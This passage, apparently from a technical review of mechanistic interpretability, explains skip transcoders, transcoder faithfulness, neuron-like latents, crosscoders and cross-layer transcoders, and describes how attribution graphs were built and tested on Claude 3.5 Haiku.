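The matrix $W_{skip}$ can learn the linear part of the layer's function, so the latents only need to represent the rest. Llama 3.1 70B described about 500 latents from each dictionary, and its score on the fuzzing test was the measure of interpretability. Half of the test examples were active, so guessing would score 50%.

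| Model and active latents | Fuzzing: autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Rise in loss: autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

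The plain transcoders were easier to describe than the autoencoders but preserved the model's predictions less well. The skip transcoders did better than the autoencoders on both counts. Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop training autoencoders on MLP outputs and use skip transcoders instead. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) focused on skip transcoders for the same reasons.

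Transcoders, however, had about as much absorption as autoencoders, as one would expect, since changing the target doesn't remove the reward for using fewer latents. They also describe only what one layer adds to the residual stream, whereas an autoencoder can describe the whole stream. The skip matrix is a dense part of the computation that no latent explains. Paulo and colleagues expected it not to interfere with tracing connections, but they did not test this.

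High labelling scores also don't show that a transcoder works like the layer it replaces, since even latents trained on a transformer with random weights can score well.

### The same output by a different mechanism

If an autoencoder's latents are interpretable and reconstruct an activation, they are at least a valid description of what the activation contains. A transcoder must meet a stricter standard, because it is supposed to show how the layer computes its output. It can predict the layer's outputs by a different method, just as different algorithms can sort a list and give the same result. Olah (2025) calls this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal Anthropic note that he describes as very preliminary. An unfaithful transcoder might work well on ordinary text but fail on unusual inputs, where a correct explanation would be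 most useful.

His example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with the first three coordinates equal to 1 and the rest 0. Call this input $p$. The transcoder now also learned a latent that fired on $p$ and produced $p$:

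$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The latents for the three separate coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$. This lets the transcoder use one latent instead of three, but it has memorised an input that the layer does not treat differently from others.

Small changes to the input expose the difference. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product on $p$ is 3, so the latent's activation is 1 and its output is correct. If the third coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, the activation falls to 0.9 and the first three outputs become $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ instead of the correct $(1, 1, 0.9)$. In the real layer each output depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder each of these three outputs depends on all three inputs.

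The Jacobian captures such differences. It is the matrix of slopes whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the absolute value layer at $p$, the slopes linking different coordinates are all zero, while the memorising latent makes them all 1 among the first three coordinates. Olah therefore added a penalty for the gap between the two Jacobians:

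$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{TC} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which can be estimated during training with little compute by using random vectors. The penalty removed the memorising latent in the toy problem but left some others slightly rotated. It also has a loophole, because a latent with large weights and a very negative offset can change the Jacobian a lot while barely firing.

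A memorising latent in a real transcoder may accurately reflect the model, because language models do memorise some passages. But the latent looks the same whether the model or the transcoder did the memorising. A transcoder replaces only one layer and must match that layer's output, which limits how far it can diverge from the model's computation. Cross-layer transcoders can diverge further, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in which they turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps.

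### A language model with known neurons

A more realistic test needs a language model whose units we already know. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on a token. GPT-4o mini could describe these neurons far better than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. By construction, each MLP layer's output is a sparse sum of known vectors, one for each active neuron.

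They trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents, 8 of them active. For each neuron, they found the latent whose decoder vector was most similar to the vector the neuron adds. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter as large. The transcoder also did better with other values of $k$ and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs.

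A likely reason is the amortisation gap. The autoencoder receives only the sum and has to infer which vectors went into it, which a one-step encoder can't always do. The transcoder receives the same input as the neurons and could in principle copy them exactly. So the result is good evidence that a transcoder can find a layer's real mechanism when that mechanism is sparse. But an average of 0.71 is well short of a perfect match, even though the transcoder had exactly the right size and sparsity. The MLP layers of ordinary language models are also not sparse in this way.

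### Latents that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder latents with neurons in ordinary models. Their paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders: Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise*, covers 13 openly released transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The neurons in these models are gated, which means that each one multiplies two readings of its input:

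$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{gate} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{up} \cdot x$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smooth version of the ReLU, so for large positive $g$ the neuron's value is about $g\,u$. Its gradient with respect to the input is then about $u\,w_{gate} + g\,w_{up}$, which points along $w_{up} + w_{gate}$ if $g$ and $u$ are both 3, and along $w_{up} - w_{gate}$ if $g = 3$ and $u = -3$. A strongly active gated neuron therefore behaves roughly like one of two units, depending on the sign of its value, and each unit has one input direction and one output direction.

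Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same unit. We call such latents neuron-like. The first two columns of figures in the table use a similarity threshold of 0.6 at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last column uses a threshold of 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers.

| Model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter threshold |
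|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32,000 latents) | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

Neuron-like latents are a minority of every dictionary, but they fire so often that they account for around half of the activity in the later layers of many models. The exact share depends heavily on the threshold and the layers, and is usually lower in the early layers.

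These latents also appear in behaviours that researchers had already studied. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, ablating the latents that matched those neurons reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94% to 31%. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest latents for position within a line of text followed a single neuron.

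### How much of the rest is real?

If half of the activity comes from latents that copy neurons, the case for transcoders depends on the other latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski give three reasons to doubt that those other latents reflect the layer's computation.

One way to compare a transcoder with the layer it replaces is by their Jacobians. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents, each contributing the product of its decoder and encoder vectors, so any group of latents can be measured separately. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone reached the same figure, while the other latents together reached only about 0.05. An equal number of the layer's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

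This comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, and a latent that copies a neuron copies one of the sum's terms. Olah also expects superposition to blur the Jacobian, so that even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly. But a latent that correctly combined several neurons should still improve the match, and the other latents, as a group, barely improved it. The test covers only small changes to the input, and the study didn't measure faithfulness under larger interventions such as setting a latent to zero.

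Another reason is that few of the other latents recur across training runs. The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random seed. Of 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron-like. Of a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of these were neuron-like. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neuron units, counting each sign separately.

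The third reason is that most other latents in the TopK transcoders had not moved far from their random initialization. Their encoder vectors had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, compared with about zero for neuron-like latents.

The last two findings don't hold for every design. In JumpReLU transcoders with about 262,000 latents, 67,000 latents recurred between seeds but only 13,000 were neuron-like, so at least four fifths of the recurring latents were something else. Most live latents had also moved well away from their starting directions. The paper doesn't explain the other recurring latents, which are hard to reconcile with its claim that only neuron-like latents correspond reliably to something in the layer. The TopK transcoders were also trained on only about 500 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in the study by Paulo and colleagues, so some of the TopK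 latents may have needed more training.

Transcoders with equally low reconstruction error can give very different accounts of what a layer does. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder whose encoder vectors started along neuron directions instead of random ones. At the end of training, 92% of its encoder vectors had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. It reached the same loss as the randomly started transcoder, and did so faster.

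### Predictions, reconstructions and word pairs

A layer's most active neurons can also stand in for the whole layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only these neurons on each token and set the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this initially gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean. After they trained a single matrix to correct the output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, in all the models tested. The neurons' FVU was still much higher than the transcoders'.

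So a transcoder can reconstruct more of a layer's output without preserving more of what matters for predictions. Adding a skip connection and other terms to the neurons' output likewise lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. However, the researchers trained their correction partly on the KL divergence, which gives it an advantage over a transcoder trained only on reconstruction error. A fairer comparison would give the transcoder the same short training.

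Transcoder latents were much better than neurons at detecting specific word pairs. The researchers collected 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched the first six layers for the latent and the neuron that best distinguished each pair from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. For Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the selected latents and almost none of the selected neurons. This fits the earlier finding in Pythia that early layers spread compound words over several neurons.

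The result depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen3 4B, the pass rate was 21.7% with a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% with an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% with neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, 20.1% of the chosen neurons passed.

Latents can also be more specific than the neurons they resemble. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their highest activations, but harder when the examples came from their whole activation range. Neuron-like latents typically fired only about a third as often as the matching neuron, so each may respond to just one of the neuron's several meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and the transcoder combined neurons like these into latents specific to red.

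Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the word pairs and the colour as distinct units. They recommend comparing any transcoder with a baseline of about 64 of the layer's most active neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Their work was partly motivated by that of Arora and colleagues, who built sparse circuits directly from neurons earlier in 2026.

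## Crosscoders that span layers

A dictionary trained on one layer can miss part of a feature, because a transformer may build the feature over several layers. And when a feature stays in the residual stream, a separate dictionary at each layer will learn it again. To address both problems, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the crosscoder, a single dictionary that covers many layers, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

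### Features that span several layers

All MLP layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers work almost in parallel, except that the later one also receives the earlier one's output. A model with more layers than a computation needs can therefore split a single step of that computation between two layers.

Suppose a neuron in layer 10 fires for Polish surnames and chess openings, and a neuron in layer 11 fires for Polish surnames and tax law. Neither neuron identifies the surnames by itself, but the two together usually do, because chess and tax law rarely occur on the same token. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on the output of either MLP layer alone can't use the combination. One trained on the residual stream after layer 11 can, but one trained after layer 10 would have only layer 10's contribution to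 the feature.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the problem of repeated features with a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers. The MLPs at the third and fourth of these layers combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. Five separate autoencoders, one per layer, would learn 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents. A graph of the causal links between these latents would need 14 arrows, ten of which would only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents and two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

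McDougall and colleagues ran into this redundancy with Gemma 3. To save training time, they tried to start their multi-layer dictionaries from the latents of autoencoders already trained on single layers. Simply joining these latents produced duplicates at different layers for roughly the same concept. They then went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they ruled out the later latents whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector.

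### The equations

A crosscoder computes one code $z$ from the activations $x_\ell$ at all the layers it covers, then reconstructs each of them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x_\ell + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{dec}^{\ell}\, z + b_{dec}^{\ell}$$

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer. Its reading is the sum of what its encoder vectors pick up across the layers. The loss adds the reconstruction errors and charges each latent for its decoder vectors $d_i^{\ell}$:

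$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert_2$$

For example, suppose a feature of strength 2 points along $(1, 0)$ at one layer and along $(0, 1)$ at the next, and nothing else is active. The activations are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. A latent with encoder vectors $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ and no offset receives 1 from each layer, so its value is 2. With decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, it reconstructs both activations exactly. An ordinary autoencoder trained on both layers together would need two latents, one for each direction.

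Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are special cases of crosscoders. With only one layer, a crosscoder is a standard sparse autoencoder that weights its sparsity penalty by the length of the decoder vectors. A transcoder is a crosscoder that covers an MLP layer's input and output but computes its latents from only the input and reconstructs only the output.

A latent has a single value per token, however many layers it covers, so its decoder vectors fix its relative strength across layers. If a model keeps a feature until the last layer in some texts and erases it halfway in others, one latent can't reconstruct both cases accurately.

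### What the penalty favours

The loss penalizes the sum of a latent's decoder norms across layers. An alternative is to join the latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalize its norm. For a latent with a decoder norm of 3 at one layer and 4 at another, the sum is 7 and the joint norm is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. For a latent with norms of 5 and 0, both are 5. At equal activation, the two latents add the same total squared length to the reconstructions, but the single-layer latent has a smaller penalty under the sum.

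The sum also makes comparisons with separate autoencoders fair. Two single-layer latents with norms of 3 and 4 that always fire together have a total penalty of 7. Merging them into one shared latent leaves the penalty unchanged, though it frees a latent for something else. Under the joint norm, merging them would reduce the penalty from 7 to 5, so a crosscoder would get a lower loss just for spreading its latents over layers.

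Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They note that the joint norm gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model, so it may suit work where layer-specific latents don't matter. TopK rules and L0 penalties count a latent once no matter how many layers it writes to, so they don't favor latents confined to one layer.

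### Which layers a latent may read

The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning a latent can read from later layers and write to earlier ones. This is fine for listing what a model represents. But if a latent helps reconstruct layer 3 and fires because of something it read at layer 15, it can't be a step in the model's computation at layer 3. Two other forms restrict which layers a latent can read from and write to.

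| Form | What a latent reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All covered layers | All covered layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | Only what the model computes from there on, such as the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones |

The strictly causal form in the table is the cross-layer transcoder. Papers differ on what "causal crosscoder" means. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the term for a crosscoder that predicts later layers from earlier ones, while Barez and colleagues use it for any crosscoder in which information from later layers can't affect earlier ones.

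Causal crosscoders can shorten an explanation. If one latent detects something at layer 1 and writes it to every later layer, and this causes a latent that reads at layer 10 to fire, a single connection links the two. With separate autoencoders, the explanation would have to pass through a copy of the same feature at each layer in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the shorter account probably differs from what the model does. A strictly causal crosscoder also can't represent what attention does, because it predicts each position's outputs from that position alone.

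Weakly causal crosscoders need more decoder vectors than separate autoencoders do. If each of four layers has $F$ latents, those that read the first layer need four decoder vectors each, those that read the second need three, and so on, for a total of $10F$, compared with $4F$ for four separate autoencoders. With 18 layers, the totals are $171F$ and $18F$. McDougall and colleagues kept the growth in computation roughly linear by computing only with active latents, but they still trained each Gemma 3 crosscoder on only four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

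### The experiments of October 2024

Lindsey and colleagues published their experiments as a preliminary research update and asked readers to treat them like results presented at a lab meeting. They trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders trained with the same L1 coefficient.

Whether a crosscoder does better than separate autoencoders for each layer depends on whether they are compared at equal numbers of latents or equal compute. Training a crosscoder with 100,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 autoencoders with 100,000 latents each, or 1.8 million in total. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss, which shows that the layers share a lot of structure. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to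 reach the same loss.

When the researchers counted active latents across the whole model, the crosscoder needed far fewer than the autoencoders to reach a given reconstruction error. A feature that persists through all 18 layers adds one latent to the crosscoder's total and up to 18 to the autoencoders'. The gap therefore mostly measures how much the layers repeat each other. Grouping autoencoder latents that fire on the same tokens could in principle remove the repeats afterwards, but differences between training runs make this difficult.

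The team plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents across layers. Most peaked at one layer and faded before and after it, some abruptly, but many kept a substantial norm at most or all layers. We'd expect this spread from cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues say it could also occur if one layer produces a feature completely and the next just amplifies it.

A latent's decoder directions also drifted substantially across layers, even between layers where the norm stayed high, though they remained much more similar than chance would predict. One latent persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Yun and colleagues' 2021 dictionary used the same directions at all layers, so it would have treated such a feature as several different ones. A crosscoder treats it as one feature if it is active on the same tokens across layers.

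A crosscoder whose latents were each restricted to a window of neighbouring layers did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. The restriction was meant to save compute, since many latents faded at layers away from their peak. But the loss improved almost steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no width gave most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute.

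Weakly causal crosscoders used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder and slightly less efficiently than separate autoencoders. However, they needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder to reach a similar loss.

The researchers did not systematically test whether people could interpret the latents, but they had the impression that the latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary autoencoders.

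### Before and after an MLP layer

Another experiment trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP layer and the output of that layer. The encoder read only the residual stream, while the decoder reconstructed both. A transcoder reconstructs only the output, so we can't use it to tell which features were already in the residual stream.

Lindsey and colleagues compared each latent's decoder norms for the residual stream and the MLP output, and found three clear groups. Some latents contributed almost only to reconstructing the residual stream, some to both, and some almost only to the MLP output. The last group should represent features that the layer had newly computed. The penalty may have exaggerated the gaps between the groups, because penalizing the sum of the norms tends to push small norms to zero.

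Since the encoder reads only the layer's input, one can trace a new latent back to the latents that activate it, using the same dot products as for transcoders. One new latent fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each latent that activated it responded to one of these words in specific contexts. The researchers often saw a layer combine specific cases into a more abstract concept in this way, though they had only looked at examples informally.

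The shared latents may explain the drift between layers. Their directions before and after the MLP layer were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was weak and varied widely. The layer seems to preserve the content of many features but change their direction.

### Do the latents really depend on several layers?

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that decoder norms make crosscoder latents look more spread out than they are. They trained acausal crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models with up to 2 billion parameters. For each latent $i$ they calculated

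$$\text{coherence}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell s_i^{\ell}}{\max_\ell s_i^{\ell}}$$

which runs from 1, when everything comes from one layer, to 8, when all layers count equally. In norm coherence, $s_i^{\ell}$ is the decoder norm at layer $\ell$. In functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the latent's value when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of that layer's activation.

A latent might receive 3 from one layer and 0.1 from each of the other seven, with no offset. Its functional coherence would be 3.7/3, or about 1.2, but if its decoder norms were all equal, its norm coherence would be 8. The trained crosscoders had a similar gap, with an average norm coherence above 7 and a functional coherence of about 2.

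Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. Their measurement alone doesn't support this, because decoder norms describe where a latent writes and functional coherence describes where it reads. If a feature persists through eight layers, the encoder can detect it at one and the decoder can still reconstruct it at all eight. Every latent in a weakly causal crosscoder works this way by design and has a functional coherence of 1. Low functional coherence is more worrying for a feature that several layers build together.

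The crosscoders' poor results on the other tests are harder to dismiss. They reconstructed activations less well than separate autoencoders on all four models, explaining 78% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, where the autoencoders explained 87%. They also did much worse at probing on three of the four models. The table gives the average F1 score, as a percentage, of the best single latent on six classification tasks.

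| Model | Autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The last two columns show the paper's proposed fixes, factorising and masking. Factorising builds all the encoder and decoder vectors from a smaller set of shared components, so a latent's vectors at different layers are no longer independent. Masking hides each layer's activation from the encoder 5% of the time but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct it, which penalises latents that rely on one layer.

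Factorising alone gave the best probing scores but left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled the coherence but lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. Reading from only about two layers therefore can't be why the standard crosscoder probed badly. A shortage of latents doesn't explain it either, since the factorised version had the same number of latents and about as many parameters.

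Masking may still change what the latents represent. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma, the latents with the highest functional coherence included one for US states and cities, and those with the lowest included detectors for digits and closing brackets. These examples come from the extremes, and each result in the paper comes from a single training run.

McDougall and colleagues also list matching latents between neighbouring layers as an open problem. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) give each layer its own latents and train them to predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. On eight models, this gave closer matches between neighbouring layers than the methods they compared it with, including crosscoders. But they acknowledge that the training objective partly overlaps with their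 measure of a match, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked as intended.

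## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines features of transcoders and crosscoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, as in a transcoder, and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, similar to a crosscoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used CLTs to build attribution graphs, which map how a language model arrives at its next token on a particular prompt.

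### Reading at one layer and writing to many

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, and $y_\ell$ the output of that MLP. The CLT computes

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

The reconstruction of layer 3's output, for example, is the sum of what the latents at layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Ameisen and colleagues trained all the layers together on

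$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2\, z_i)$$

where $i$ runs over all latents, $d_i$ joins all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A latent for which $c \lVert d_i \rVert_2 z_i$ is 3 costs $0.995\lambda$, and doubling its value adds almost nothing. The penalty therefore works much like a count of active latents and barely shrinks the strong ones.

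The drawback of a CLT is its large decoder, which needs $L(L+1)/2$ matrices for $L$ layers, as in a weakly causal crosscoder. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a CLT with 32,768 latents at each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Its decoder has 666 matrices, compared with 36 for separate per-layer transcoders. Because the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, these matrices contain about 89 billion parameters, roughly eleven times as many as Qwen3-8B itself.

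A CLT can make up for this by needing fewer latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

### The full and the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

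The full replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstructions for every MLP output. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, so errors build up. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

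To explain one particular prompt, the researchers used a local replacement model instead. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded its activations, and made two further changes:

- They froze the attention patterns and the numbers that normalisation divides by, so that these keep their recorded values.
- They added the CLT's error back at every layer and token, as experimenters do when they edit an autoencoder's latents, and held it constant.

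The local model reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt by construction, because the error terms, as Shi and colleagues put it, absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The match is therefore not evidence of the CLT's quality, and it would hold even if the CLT always output zero. The local model is useful because freezing removes every nonlinearity except the latents' own thresholds, which makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear.

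### A graph for one prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a companion paper about Haiku, introduces the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

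The graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active latent at each token, each error term, and each likely next token. An edge from a latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^T J_\ell\, e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ combines all the paths from that write to the input of $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If we ignore attention and normalisation, $J_\ell$ is the identity, and the expression reduces to the transcoder's dot product summed over several layers.

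As an invented example, suppose a Texas latent reads at layer 5 with an activation of 2, and a latent promoting the word "Austin" reads at layer 8. If the terms for layers 5, 6 and 7 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the edge between the two latents has a weight of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Latents that promote capitals in general might contribute 0.9, an error node 0.4, and everything else −0.3. These contributions add up to exactly the "Austin" latent's reading, 2.2. One backward pass from a node gives all of its incoming edges.

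Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edge weights and scales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. A path whose two edges have shares of 0.5 and 0.4 adds 0.2. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

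A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group latents that play the same role. For example, on a prompt about the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that worked in every case.

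For the Dallas prompt, the grouped graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also shows a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test its explanation in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this by suppressing groups of latents, setting them to negative multiples of their values, or by activating other groups in their place.

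| Change made in Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The Texas latents weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and the Texas latents hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas latents with California latents, taken from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

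The last result is the best evidence for an intermediate step. If Haiku had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital.

Some of the other agreement between the interventions and the graph is automatic, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed at their edited values up to a chosen layer, and within that range a latent's direct effects must match the graph. The effects in later layers, especially on the model's answer, are the real test. The edits were also large, and in the methods paper the researchers chose the range of layers that gave the biggest effect on the output.

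Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts by ablating every latent. A latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. They also made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. The two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further with each layer, so a graph is better evidence for short links between latents than for long chains.

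### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes along paths starting at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

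In a small example, the output gets 80% of its input from latent B and 20% from an error node. B gets half its input from latent A and half from an error node, and A gets all of its input from a token. The only unbroken path has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, so the replacement score is 0.4. The influence weights are 1 for the output, 0.8 for B and 0.4 for A. The completeness score is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1}{1 + 0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.73$$

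Completeness is higher because it gives credit for the explained part of B's input even though half of what reached B is unexplained.

For one prompt on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores were closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. CLTs also scored higher on average across their test prompts. Pruning a graph lowers its scores because the pruned nodes count as errors. On one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 55 nodes had 0.70.

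CLTs also shorten the paths through attribution graphs. On an analogy between capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced them with latents at layer 1 that write to all the later layers.

The CLT graph is easier to read, but it may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph is mechanistically unfaithful because it leaves this out.

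### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the best-known result of 2025, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line, and latents for the rhyming sound fed into them. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

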